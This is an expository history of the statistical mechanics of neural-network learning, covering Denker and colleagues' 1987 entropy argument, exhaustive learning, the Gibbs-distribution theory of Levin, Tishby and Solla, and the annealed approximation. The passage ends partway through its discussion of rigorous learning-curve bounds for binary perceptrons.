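# The statistical mechanics of learning at Bell Labs: Denker, Solla, Tishby and the theory of generalization

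## What it means for a network to generalize: the 1987 paper by Denker and colleagues

The statistical mechanics of learning applies the methods of statistical physics to machines that learn from examples. Physicists can describe a gas without tracking individual molecules, by working out what holds for nearly all the arrangements the molecules could take. Researchers similarly consider every neural network that training could have produced and try to work out how often such a network is right about examples it was not trained on. Being right about such examples is called generalization, and the theory's main aim is to explain it.

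Much of the early work came from AT&T Bell Laboratories. In 1987 the journal Complex Systems published *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, a long paper by seven researchers. Six of them (John Denker, Daniel Schwartz, Ben Wittner, Sara Solla, Richard Howard and Lawrence Jackel) worked at the laboratory in Holmdel, New Jersey. The seventh, John Hopfield, held posts at both Bell Labs and the California Institute of Technology. His papers on networks with an energy function had already drawn many statistical physicists into the subject. Solla later worked on a fuller probabilistic theory with Naftali Tishby and Esther Levin, who was at the Technion in Haifa when she first published with Solla in 1988.

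Physicists had a professional reason to think in terms of large collections. In their textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation* (1991), the physicists Hertz, Krogh and Palmer wrote that networks resemble many systems in condensed matter physics because both consist of many interacting parts and have properties that emerge from the interaction.

### Layered networks, training and error

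A layered network consists of simple units arranged in rows. The first row holds the input, the last gives the output, and the rows between them contain "hidden" units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the row below, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a smooth rising function g:

Vᵢ = g(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Vⱼ + bᵢ)

The architecture fixes the number of rows, the number of units in each row, and which units connect. The weights W and the biases b remain adjustable, and each setting of them determines the function the network computes from inputs to outputs.

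Training is a search for a good setting of the weights. The trainer presents inputs with known answers, measures how far the outputs O are from the targets T, and changes the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the discrepancy, a procedure called gradient descent. This discrepancy, the training error, is commonly measured as half the sum of (O − T)² over all the examples. The generalization error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new example drawn from the same source.

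The two can differ a good deal, and no training can bring the second below a certain minimum. Hopfield (1987), in *Learning algorithms and probability distributions in feed-forward and feed-back networks*, trained a small network on 20 cases to diagnose appendicitis from eight noisy, artificial measurements, then tested it on 200 new cases. A perfect expert who saw only the measurements would have erred on 8.4% of cases. With so few training cases, the form of the answers affected the network's accuracy. It erred on 12.6% when it learned from the patients' true conditions, but matched the expert's 8.4% when each training case came with the expert's probability of appendicitis instead of a yes or no.

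### Why the examples do not settle the answer

A deeper difficulty than noise is that more than one rule can fit the same training examples. A network with three binary inputs and one binary output has 2³ = 8 possible input patterns. A rule may assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, known as Boolean functions. Suppose training supplies the correct answers for five patterns. The table shows three simple rules that agree with all five.

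| Input | Answer given in training | At least two ones | Exactly two ones | Third bit on, and at least one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Eight functions fit, one for each way of filling in the last three rows. On any unseen pattern, four of them output 0 and four output 1. Whatever the true rule is, one of the eight gets all three unseen patterns right, three get two right, three get one right, and one gets none. On average they score the same as coin tossing. More examples would shrink the list, but the remaining functions would still split evenly on every unseen pattern. To do better than chance, a learner needs some preference among functions that comes from outside the data.

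The problem is worse at realistic sizes. In an example from Hertz and colleagues with 30 binary inputs and 1,000 training examples, more than 2 raised to the power of one billion functions fit the examples. Maxwell, Giles and Lee (1987), in *Generalization in Neural Networks*, concluded at about the same time that without prior knowledge, learning a concept from a fraction of its examples is not a well-defined problem.

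Denker and colleagues therefore began by defining their terms. In the textbook's account of their scheme, there is a universe of possible input-output pairs, some of which obey a rule R. The experimenter trains the network on a memorization set T, drawn from the pairs that obey R, then tests it on a separate extraction set X, drawn from the same pairs. Success on X is the evidence that the network has extracted the rule, since success on T demonstrates only memorization. Every function that agrees with T counts as a valid way of extending it, so a network that fails on X may have learned T correctly but found a different rule that also fits it.

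### Entropy as a count of what remains open

Denker and colleagues regarded their proposal for measuring the entropy, or information content, of a learning task as the most important part of the paper. A short companion paper, Denker and Wittner's *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* (1988), gives a simplified version of the argument. It describes a huge number of imaginary replicas of one network, with the same architecture but different weights. Learning consists of showing every replica the training examples and discarding the replicas that answer wrongly, without adjusting any weights. Denker and Wittner call this the ensemble viewpoint, and it turns a question about a training procedure into one about counting replicas.

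Denker and colleagues then sort the replicas into bins, one for each function they compute. With N binary inputs there are 2^(2^N) conceivable functions. If the architecture can produce all of them, and each example eliminates on average at most half of the bins, then at least 2^N examples are needed to leave a single bin. But there are only 2^N possible input patterns. Training a completely general network until only one function remains therefore requires every possible input, which leaves no new cases to generalize to.

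Now suppose that the architecture can produce only 2^S₀ functions, with S₀ much smaller than 2^N. Denker and Wittner call S₀ the initial entropy. About S₀ well-chosen examples are then enough to single out one function, which gives the output for all the remaining patterns.

In the three-input case, a network might be built so that its output depends only on the number of ones in the input. There are four possible counts, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions and the initial entropy is 4 bits. The five training examples in the table determine the outputs for zero, one and two ones, which leaves two functions, "at least two ones" and "exactly two ones". They agree on 100 and 110 and differ only on 111. The restriction therefore gives correct predictions for 100 and 110 if the true rule depends only on the count. If the true rule were the one in the last column, both remaining functions would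 be wrong on 110.

The example also shows what Denker and colleagues meant by the efficiency with which a network extracts information. Five training examples removed only 3 bits of entropy, because 010 gave the same information as 001, and 101 the same as 011. At perfect efficiency each training example would remove one bit, and the entropy after p examples would be S₀ − p. Hertz and colleagues credit the 1987 paper with using this idea to bound the number of examples a task requires and to estimate how efficient training is.

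Counting bins treats all functions alike, which real networks do not. Some functions occupy a large share of the possible weight settings and others a tiny one. The more general definition uses the share R(f) that belongs to each function f:

S = −Σ R(f) log₂ R(f)

When K functions have equal shares, the entropy is log₂ K. When the shares are unequal, it can be far lower. If half of the weight settings computed one of the 256 three-input functions and the rest were divided equally among the other 255, the entropy would be about 5 bits instead of 8. This weakens the argument against completely general networks, because a network that can compute every function may still generalize if a large share of its weight settings compute functions like the true one.

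Computing S₀ exactly is infeasible for a network of useful size, but Denker and Wittner found a way to estimate it. The number of functions cannot exceed the number of distinguishable weight settings, so they counted the bits needed to write the weights down. For a unit with N incoming connections, weights much larger than the relevant signal, or much smaller than 1/N of it, are not useful, so roughly log N bits per weight are enough. For L fully connected layers of N units, the total is about L·N²·log N bits. Many settings also compute the same function. With ten hidden units, renumbering the units and reversing the signs of all weights into and out of any of them gives more than 3.7 billion equivalent settings.

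For two layers of 30 units, the formula gives about 9,000 bits, compared with more than a billion for a completely general network with 30 inputs. The estimate is rough, but engineers could use it to judge how much data a proposed design would need. Other speakers at the same conference had reached similar formulas for a different quantity, the number of arbitrary patterns that a network can memorize. The agreement makes sense, because as long as a network can still store any set of answers, its success on the training set is no evidence of how it will do on new cases.

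### The comparison with curve fitting

Denker and colleagues compared networks with the polynomials that scientists fit to measurements. A fitted curve supplies values between the measured points and averages out noise, and a network does both for Boolean and other functions. A polynomial with too many coefficients passes through every point but swings wildly in between. Similarly, a network with too many weights can match every training example but give erratic outputs for other inputs, which is now called overfitting.

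The comparison holds only if networks have a counterpart to the low-order polynomials. In 1987 Denker and colleagues called these counterparts "network efficiently representable functions", or NERFs. A network can compute a NERF with a number of units that grows only as a power of the number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer can represent any Boolean function of N inputs if that layer has 2^N units, one for each input pattern, but such a network is just a lookup table. The hope was that nearly all the rules people care about are NERFs. Hertz and colleagues reported in 1991 that little was known about NERFs, and that it was hard to find a useful Boolean function that was definitely not one.

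The analogy was also discouraging, because finding a suitable representation is generally an ill-posed problem, meaning it has many solutions or its solutions change greatly when the data change a little. Mathematicians treat such problems by adding constraints, which they call regularization, but Denker and colleagues warned that a hard combinatorial search remains even then.

### Counting clumps: the contiguity problem

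To test these ideas, the group needed a task that people find easy and that has a known solution. They used the contiguity problem, which is to classify a string of binary digits by how many unbroken clumps of ones it contains. The string 0110011100 has two clumps, and 0101101111 has three. In one version, the task is only to decide whether there are two or more.

A person can solve it by moving along the string and counting the places where a clump begins. Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, describe a network that also counts these places. Each hidden unit covers a different position and takes input from at most two neighbouring digits. It has a weight of +1 from the digit at its position, −1 from the digit to the left, and a bias of −0.5, so it switches on only where a one follows a zero or starts the string. The output unit adds up these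 signals and compares the total with a threshold.

A fully connected network has no information about the order of its inputs, which is what makes the task easy for people. If the ten positions were shuffled in some fixed way, a person would find the rule baffling, but the network would face exactly the same problem with its connections relabelled. Hertz and colleagues report that a fully connected network learns the ten-input task fairly quickly, but that the difficulty rises rapidly with the number of inputs. Maxwell and colleagues found that an ordinary two-layer network learned contiguity very slowly and generalized little on small problems, while a network of "high-order" units, which can respond to products of inputs, learned it efficiently. This is unsurprising, because a product of two neighbouring digits is enough to detect the start of a clump.

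Solla and colleagues varied the architecture systematically. They trained on 100 of the 792 ten-digit strings with two or three clumps, using 50 of each kind. Each hidden unit received input from only two to six adjacent digits. They also compared the usual squared error with a logarithmic measure, the relative entropy between the target and output probabilities. The table gives averages over the runs that learned all 100 training strings.

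| Digits seen by each hidden unit | New strings correct, squared error | New strings correct, relative entropy | Passes through the training set, squared error | Passes, relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 339 | 84 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 1,995 | 593 |
| 4 | 90% | 81% | 2,077 | 269 |
| 5 | 73% | 74% | 2,161 | 225 |
| 6 | 68% | 68% | 2,147 | 189 |

No network in the table made errors on its training strings. Those with wider fields could have computed the clump-counting solution by setting the extra weights to zero, but training led them to other solutions. The better error measure made training up to eleven times faster but did not improve generalization. Solla and colleagues concluded that a cleverer search would not help much without constraints, because solutions with zero training error differ widely in how well they generalize. However, in the narrowest design, with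 two digits per unit, gradient descent often got stuck before it had learned the training set, which never happened with wider fields.

A related Bell Labs study, *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988), described the result in terms of entropy. Narrower fields lower the entropy of the architecture before training starts, and generalization improves systematically as the entropy falls. This result supports the theory well, but only on one small artificial task, where the experimenters knew beforehand which restriction suited the rule.

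### Solutions that people prefer, and how to build them in

The clump-counting network is an example of what Denker and colleagues called the "symmetric, low-order, local solutions that humans seem to prefer". They found that a network with more resources than the task requires does not settle into such solutions from the vast number available. Even if a network starts at the human solution, the generalized delta method (the standard gradient-descent procedure for layered networks) and its relatives usually do not bring it back after a small disturbance to the weights.

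This may be partly because the training error depends only on the answers to the training examples. If a change to the weights spoils the symmetry but leaves those answers correct, gradient descent does little or nothing to correct it. Very few weight settings also come close to the clump-counting solution. With ten inputs and ten hidden units, full connection gives 100 weights in the first layer, and the solution needs 81 of them to be zero and the rest to follow one repeated pattern. The other solutions still fit everything the network was shown. People judge them to be failures because of an assumption about order and neighbourhood that the training set does not contain.

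The remedy is to supply the assumption. Denker and colleagues reported that there are ways of programming a preference for approximate, chosen symmetries into a network. Hertz and colleagues describe several devices of this general kind without crediting them all to the 1987 paper. The bluntest is to remove connections, as in the experiment with narrow fields. A gentler one keeps every connection but adds a penalty to the training error:

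E = E₀ + λ Σ K(j,k) Wⱼₖ²

Here E₀ is the ordinary error, K(j,k) grows with the distance between hidden unit j and input k, and λ sets the strength of the preference. Long-range weights can still develop, but only if they reduce the ordinary error by more than they increase the penalty. Similarly, penalizing the difference between two weights that a symmetry would make equal encourages that symmetry. Weight sharing enforces the symmetry exactly by making groups of units at different positions use identical weights.

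The group soon tried this on a practical problem. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues, including Denker, Howard and Jackel, built constraints from the task into the architecture of a network that read digits for the U.S. Postal Service. LeCun, Denker and Solla then removed more weights using the method described in *Optimal Brain Damage*, which cites the 1987 paper as part of the theoretical case that too many weights harm generalization when data are limited. According to Hertz and colleagues, the pruned and retrained network had about a quarter as many free parameters. To get 99% of the accepted digits right, it had to reject about 9% of the test images, compared with about 12% for the original network.

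That result was encouraging for the view that a network should be no more general than its task demands, but it does not make the number of weights a reliable guide to generalization. Many later networks have had far more weights than training examples and have generalized well. The counting argument is compatible with this because it treats learning as a process of elimination, in which every network that fits the examples remains a candidate. Denker and Wittner stated that their calculation did not involve the dynamics of learning. A real training run follows a single path through the weight settings, and Hertz and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that the learning rule may favour some of the remaining regions over others.

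## Averaging over all networks that fit: exhaustive learning and the theory of Levin, Tishby and Solla

Denker and Wittner used imaginary replicas to estimate how many examples it takes to eliminate all but one function. They did not show how well a network would perform before that point, which depends on the quality of the replicas that survive each round of elimination. Daniel Schwartz, by then at GTE Laboratories, took up this question with Vijay Samalam of GTE and with Solla and Denker of Bell Labs. Their 1990 paper, *Exhaustive Learning*, showed that the whole learning curve, meaning the average success rate on new examples as a function of the number of training examples, follows from a single distribution that exists before any training.

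### Deriving the learning curve

Let g be the probability that a particular network answers a new example correctly. The networks in an untrained ensemble have many different values of g, and ρ₀(g) is the share of the prior at each value. Now draw m training examples independently from the source. A network with ability g gets all of them right with probability g^m. Averaged over training sets, a fraction g^m of the networks at that value therefore survives, and the survivors have the distribution

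ρₘ(g) = g^m ρ₀(g) / ∫ g^m ρ₀(g) dg

The average ability of the survivors is the learning curve:

G(m) = ∫ g^(m+1) ρ₀(g) dg / ∫ g^m ρ₀(g) dg

The generalization error is 1 − G(m). Nothing on the right-hand side refers to a particular training set or to a method of training.

One step in this derivation is approximate. For any single training set, the average ability of the surviving networks is their summed ability divided by their number. The formula averages the sum and the number separately over training sets and then divides, instead of averaging the ratio. Physicists call this the annealed approximation. It is exact when every training set of a given size eliminates the same share of the ensemble, and Hertz and colleagues expected it to be good as long as m is small compared with the number of possible inputs.

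The three-input network whose output depends only on the number of ones is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its 16 functions have equal shares and the true rule is "at least two ones". Any first example eliminates exactly eight functions, so the formula is exact for m = 1 and gives 0.656. Five random examples can leave between one and eight functions, depending on how often they repeat the same count. The formula then gives 0.872, which is below the true average of 0.900 because a ratio of averages gives extra weight to uninformative training sets, which leave many functions.

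### Exponential and gradual improvement

The shape of the curve depends on which abilities are present in the ensemble. Suppose that 1% of the networks are perfect and the other 99% do no better than a coin toss. Then

G(m) = (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5^(m+1)) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5^m)

Suppose instead that g is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two integrals are then 1/(m+2) and 1/(m+1), so G(m) = (m+1)/(m+2).

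| Training examples | 1% perfect, 99% at chance | g spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.537 | 0.800 |
| 7 | 0.782 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.917 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 0.941 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.955 |

No individual network improves in either column. In the first column, the perfect networks grow from 1% of the survivors to 56% after seven examples and 91% after ten, because each example removes half of the coin-tossers. The average error falls slowly at first because the coin-tossers initially outnumber the perfect networks 99 to 1. Once the perfect networks predominate, each further example roughly halves the error.

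With the even spread, by contrast, bad networks disappear quickly, but there are always some nearly perfect networks that the examples have not ruled out. A network with error δ fits all m examples with probability (1 − δ)^m, or about e^(−mδ). The examples therefore rule out most networks with error well above 1/m but few with error well below it, so the average error stays near 1/m. Halving it takes twice as many examples. If nearly perfect networks are scarcer, so that ρ₀(g) shrinks like (1 − g)^k near g = 1, the error is about (k+1)/m, the same power law with a larger constant.

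In general, if a gap ε separates the perfect networks from the next best, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−εm). If there is no gap, it falls as a power of m. With N binary inputs there are 2^N possible patterns. If these are equally likely, two different values of g must differ by at least 1/2^N, so there is always a gap of at least that size. But a gap that small has a noticeable effect only when m approaches 2^N, and by then the examples cover much of the input space and the annealed approximation is no longer reliable. Such a network could therefore follow the power law over the whole range of practical interest.

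### Enumerating a whole ensemble

Schwartz and colleagues tested the formula on networks with binary weights, so the ensemble was finite and a computer could examine all of it. The task was the two-or-more-clumps version of the contiguity problem. For each training-set size, they computed the entropy left in the ensemble and the average generalization ability.

According to Hertz and colleagues, the networks had 9 to 11 inputs. The experimenters put the measured ρ₀(g) into the formula and compared the resulting curve with a direct calculation of G(m). The curves had the same shape, including an exponential approach to perfect performance, but their values differed, which the textbook attributes to accumulated numerical errors in ρ₀(g). The agreement in shape supports the step from ρ₀(g) to the learning curve. The comparison does not test whether a network trained by gradient descent would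 follow the curve, because both calculations concern the full ensemble.

The formula is also hard to use as a forecast. Calculating g for each network requires either the true rule or many correctly answered examples, and ρ₀(g) has to be accurate where networks are rarest. Suppose one network in a billion is perfect and the rest are at chance. The formula gives G = 0.75 after about 30 examples, because halving the chance-level networks 30 times leaves about one for each perfect network. An experimenter who estimated ρ₀(g) from ten thousand random networks would almost certainly find no perfect one, and would predict that learning never begins. The number 30 is about the base-2 logarithm of a billion, so it plays the same part as the initial entropy in Denker and Wittner's argument, but for a specific rule.

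### From training error to probability

Eliminating every network that makes a mistake works only if some network makes none. With noisy data there may be no such network, and when the output is a real number, almost every network is at least slightly wrong. Training by gradient descent also reduces an error rather than eliminating networks. *Predictions and Generalization in Layered Networks* (1989), a Bell Labs abstract, notes that a low training error does not guarantee generalization, so a trainer needs some way to estimate the network's real performance during training. Because a single layered network is hard to analyse, the abstract proposes working with an ensemble. Carnevali and Patarnello were the first to take this kind of approach, in 1987.

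Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, built the theory from an assumption about the error. Let x stand for one example, an input together with its output, and let e(x,w) be the error on it of the network with weights w. The total training error is additive:

E(w) = Σᵢ e(xᵢ, w)

The next step connects this error with a probability. Suppose that each network also defines a probability p(x|w) for every possible example. A statistician would then choose the weights that maximize the likelihood of the training set, which for independent examples is the product of the values p(xᵢ|w). A network trainer chooses the weights that minimize E(w). Levin and colleagues demanded that the two criteria be equivalent. Errors add and probabilities multiply, and the function that turns sums into products is the exponential. The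 demand therefore leads to

p(x|w) = exp(−β e(x,w)) / z(β)

β is a positive constant whose value the argument does not fix, and z(β) makes the probabilities add up to one. When e is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one, p(x|w) is a bell curve centred on the network's output, with variance 1/(2β). The equivalence also requires z to be the same for all weights, or a network could gain likelihood without reducing its error. This holds exactly for squared error and real-valued outputs, because moving a bell curve does not change the area under it.

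Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each network after training, starting from the prior ρ₀(w):

ρₘ(w) = ρ₀(w) exp(−β E(w)) / Zₘ

This is a Gibbs distribution, which in physics describes a system at a fixed temperature, where a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Here the training error replaces the energy, and 1/β replaces the temperature. The normalizing constant Zₘ corresponds to the partition function in physics.

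The constant β determines how severely the distribution penalizes error. If two networks have equal prior probability and their training errors differ by 1, the better one is favoured by about 2.7 to 1 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 10. At β = 0 the examples leave the prior unchanged. As β grows without limit, only the networks with the lowest training error keep any probability. If the rule is realizable, meaning that some network of the architecture computes it exactly, this limit reproduces the elimination used in exhaustive learning. Intermediate values suit noisy data, where a perfect fit would mean fitting the noise.

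### The average prediction probability

To predict a new example, the theory averages over the ensemble. The predicted probability of x is ∫ p(x|w) ρₘ(w) dw, so networks with low training error count most. Averaging this over new examples and over training sets, again with the annealed approximation, gives

average prediction probability = ∫ g(w)^(m+1) ρ₀(w) dw / ∫ g(w)^m ρ₀(w) dw

This has the same form as the formula for exhaustive learning, but g is now the average likelihood, meaning the probability p(x|w) that network w gives an example, averaged over real examples. With yes-or-no answers and an error that counts mistakes, g again becomes the probability of a correct answer as β grows. With real-valued outputs, g is a probability density and can exceed 1.

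Levin and colleagues identified the entropy of the prediction distribution as the relevant measure of performance. It uses the logarithm of the predicted probability, so it can rank two predictors differently than the average probability does. Suppose one predictor gives two actual outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, while another gives both 0.45. The first has the slightly higher average, 0.455 against 0.45. But the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability is the number of bits needed to encode the outcome, and the first predictor needs 3.4 bits per outcome on average while the second needs only 1.15, because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The logarithm also links the theory to the Minimum Description Length principle in statistics, which prefers the model that gives the shortest encoding of the data.

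The group then used the theory to choose between network designs. Training error could not separate the designs in the earlier contiguity experiments, since every design could reach zero. A fuller account under the same title, *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), reports that the prediction probability correlated highly with generalization measured outside the training set and was useful for selecting the best architecture for the contiguity problem. This evidence, however, comes from the same small artificial task that the group had used from the start. The paper also estimates, for a simple example, how large a training set is sufficient.

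### The same theory without physics

Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), two engineers at North Carolina State University, soon showed that the theory did not need statistical mechanics. Their paper, *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, began with a thought experiment in which someone trains the same model many times, from random starting weights, until its average error on m examples reaches a target. Calculating the distribution of the trained networks would require all the details of the training procedure, but Bilbro and Van den Bout suggested that this distribution might depend less on those details than on the model, the data and the target error.

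If so, the principle of maximum entropy gives a reasonable guess: the distribution that agrees with what is known and adds the least further information. Here, that is the distribution closest to the prior, subject to the conditions that the probabilities add up to one and the average training error equals the target. Solving for it with a Lagrange multiplier for each condition gives the same Gibbs distribution, with β as the multiplier that enforces the target error.

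This derivation covers any model with adjustable parameters, even when the data are not pairs of inputs and outputs. It also leads to a slightly different measure of success, the fraction of trained models whose error on the next example is within about 1/β. Under the assumptions of Levin and colleagues, this fraction equals their average prediction probability multiplied by z(β).

Bilbro and Van den Bout first applied the theory to a problem that they could solve exactly, estimating a constant from noisy measurements. The prior is a bell curve around an initial guess, and the error is the squared distance between a measurement and the estimate. With plenty of data, the results agree with ordinary statistics. With little data and a narrow prior, the average prediction probability is highest when training stops at

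best target error = (initial guess − true value)² − variance of the noise

They define overtraining as going below this value. It occurs when the initial guess is wrong by more than the width of the prior and the training set is too small to compensate for the overly narrow prior. If the formula gives a negative number, there is no danger of overtraining, and they advise training to the smallest possible error.

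Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the guess is off by 3. The best target error is then 9 − 1 = 8. If the prior is so narrow that a few measurements cannot move the estimate, a lower target only narrows the predictions around the wrong value. Training towards zero error reduces the average prediction probability from about 0.081 to 0.004.

The exact condition depends on how one scores predictions. If the score is the average logarithm of the predicted probability, the best target in the same example is 9 + 1 = 10, and the target is never lower than the noise. Even a perfect initial guess would then not justify training to zero error, because infinitely narrow predictions give almost no probability to most of the measurements. The advice to keep training when the formula is negative therefore comes from averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms.

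### A test on 5,000 training runs

The second application used a real training procedure, competitive learning. The network's neurons are placed along a line, and the neuron nearest to each sample point moves a little towards it, so the neurons gradually gather where the data are dense. The error on a point is its distance from the nearest neuron. Bilbro and Van den Bout used 20 neurons and estimated the theory's integrals by generating random networks and measuring each one's average likelihood.

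For a target error of 0.01, the predicted curve had nearly levelled off by 40 training points. They then trained the network 5,000 times on randomly chosen sets of 40 points, to target errors between 0.005 and 0.03, and measured the error over the whole data distribution. The table shows what they expected from the theory.

| Error on the training points | Predicted overall error, 40 points | Predicted overall error, 20 points |
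|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

They judged the predictions qualitatively correct. The results scattered more widely with 20 points than with 40, by about as much as the theory suggested. A prior skewed away from the true distribution changed the height of the predicted curve but hardly changed where it levelled off. According to the theory, networks of other sizes generally needed about twice as many training points as neurons.

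This is better evidence about training than the enumeration of binary-weight networks, because the experimenters trained networks rather than selecting them from an ensemble. But it is limited to points on a line. The predictions failed when there were fewer training points than neurons, where the error function no longer corresponded even approximately to a probability. Bilbro and Van den Bout also had no experience with problems of more than about 50 weights.

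### What the physics contributes

Bilbro and Van den Bout concluded from the measurement example that the statistical mechanical theory differs from conventional Bayesian estimation only in its unusual measure of performance. This seems right about the foundations, since the Gibbs distribution follows from Bayes' rule once one has chosen the likelihood, and the learning-curve formula is ordinary probability. But the maximum-entropy derivation is still connected to physics. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the same principle in 1957 to derive the Gibbs distribution of statistical mechanics, so the two subjects share a formula because in both, one infers a distribution from a known average.

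Neither derivation gives a physical reason to believe that training leaves a network in a typical state of the ensemble, the way contact with its surroundings leaves a gas in one. Bayes' rule describes what a rational observer should believe about the weights, not where gradient descent will take them, and the maximum-entropy argument simply rests on the assumption that the details of training matter little.

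The physicists' calculation methods are harder to replace. Schwartz and colleagues could enumerate an ensemble with 11 inputs, and random sampling worked for 20 neurons, but neither method is practical for a network with thousands of weights, where good settings are far too rare to find by chance. Evaluating a partition function for an enormous number of interacting variables is a standard problem in statistical mechanics, and physicists already had approximations that become more accurate as the number of variables grows.

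## Do the predicted learning curves hold? Sudden transitions, rigorous bounds and trained networks

Tishby, Haim Sompolinsky and Sebastian Seung used physicists' methods for large systems to calculate learning curves for networks far too large to enumerate. They let the number of weights N and the number of training examples m grow together, keeping the ratio α = m/N fixed. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), they explained that m generally has to grow in proportion to N for the examples to noticeably reduce the error of a very large network.

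### Gradual and sudden learning

Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that the shape of the learning curve depends on the kind of weights. If the weights vary continuously and the training error is a smooth function of them, the generalization error eventually falls as 1/m.

The reason is easiest to see when β is small and there are many examples per weight, which physicists call the high-temperature limit. A network's total training error is then close to m times its average error on new examples, whichever examples it was trained on. Near the best setting of the weights, this average error rises quadratically in each of N directions. In a Gibbs distribution, each direction adds 1/(2β) to the total error on average. Together they add N/(2β), so the excess error per example is N/(2βm).

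Learning curves can look quite different when the weights are discrete. In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991) studied the perceptron, a network with no hidden units that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the simplest case, outputs only the sign of the sum. They found that when every weight must be +1 or −1 and the output is the sign, the generalization error drops abruptly to zero at a critical value of α, whatever the temperature. When the output was the sum itself, the error jumped only at low temperatures, and it fell to a low value rather than zero before decreasing exponentially. Their simulations matched the approximate theory closely at high temperatures but only in general shape at low ones.

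These predictions describe the ensemble, and a network in training may learn more slowly. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that, for intermediate numbers of examples, perfect generalization coexists with a metastable "spin-glass" state, named after magnetic alloys that can settle into many different disordered arrangements. Training could stay in such a state for a very long time even though the examples already favour the true rule.

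### Where the annealed approximation fails

*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* compares the annealed approximation with a more exact calculation for perceptrons. The approximation is very good for realizable rules, but it generally gets the shape of the learning curve wrong for unrealizable ones.

For example, suppose network A has an error of exactly 1 on every example, while network B has an error of 0 on half of all examples and 3 on the other half. A is better, with an average error of 1 against 1.5. On a typical set of 20 examples, their total errors are 20 and about 30, so a Gibbs distribution with β = 1 gives A about e^10, or 22,000, times the weight of B. The annealed approximation averages exp(−error) over the possible examples first, which gives 0.37 for A and 0.52 for B. After 20 examples, it therefore gives B about 1,200 times the weight of A. The mistake comes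 from rare training sets in which B has zero error on most examples, because B's weight on those sets is large enough to dominate the average.

If the rule is realizable, some network has zero error on every training set. Its average of exp(−error) is 1, the highest possible value, so no other network can get a higher average by doing unusually well on some training sets. The approximation may still give the wrong rate at which the other networks are eliminated, but it is right about which network remains.

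The more exact calculation averages the logarithm of the partition function Z, since the logarithm reflects typical training sets much better than Z does. That average is hard to compute directly, so physicists use the replica method. They calculate the average of Zⁿ, which describes n copies of the network trained on the same examples, and then extend the formula from whole numbers to n = 0. When Haussler and colleagues reviewed the method in the 1990s, nobody had rigorously justified this last step.

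The annealed approximation remained in use despite its limits. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) applies it to deep networks and repeats the warning about unrealizable rules.

### Bounds for the worst case

Computer scientists had a theory of learning curves that needed no approximations. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis defined the VC dimension d of an architecture as the largest number of inputs to which it can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If the rule is realizable, any network that fits m examples very probably has a generalization error of at most about d/m, apart from logarithmic factors. If the rule is unrealizable, the network with the lowest training error very probably has a generalization error within about √(d/m) of the lowest the architecture can achieve.

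These bounds hold for every rule and every source of examples. No bound that general can be much tighter, because every architecture has some source of examples on which it performs nearly as badly as the bounds allow. But the bounds can be very pessimistic on an ordinary source. They give no information when m is smaller than d, which researchers usually took to be about the number of weights. Yet networks that read handwritten characters sometimes generalized well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights.

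Haussler, Kearns, Seung and Tishby set out to combine the certainty of this theory with the physicists' more varied learning curves in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1994). Seung was by then at Bell Labs.

For a finite set of F networks and a realizable rule, the usual argument is short. A network with error above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any such network survives is at most F(1 − ε)^m. This is wasteful because it treats a network that is wrong half the time as if it were wrong only a fraction ε of the time. Haussler and colleagues sorted the networks into shells of equal error instead. If shell j contains Qⱼ networks with error εⱼ, then

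probability that a network with error above ε survives ≤ Σ Qⱼ (1 − εⱼ)^m

where the sum covers the shells with error above ε. The sum is the average number of bad networks that survive, which is closely related to the annealed approximation. Dividing one average by another gave only an approximate learning curve, but an average count gives a strict bound. If only 0.01 bad networks survive on average, at least 99% of training sets leave none.

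When N is large, the number of networks in a shell is often roughly exp(N s(ε)), where s(ε) is the entropy per weight in natural-logarithm units, or nats. Each term of the sum is then about

exp(N [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)])

The bracket is negative once α exceeds s(ε) divided by −ln(1 − ε), and the shell then almost certainly empties as N grows. Any network that fits the examples therefore has an error no larger than the largest ε whose shell can still have survivors.

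### The perceptron with weights of +1 or −1

Suppose the target rule is itself a perceptron with N weights of +1 or −1, and that the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. The overlap R between a candidate and the target is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half do. The two disagree on an input with probability arccos(R)/π, which is the angle between their weight vectors as a fraction of 180 degrees. A fraction (1 − R)/2 of the weights differ, so the entropy per weight at overlap R is H((1 − R)/2), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

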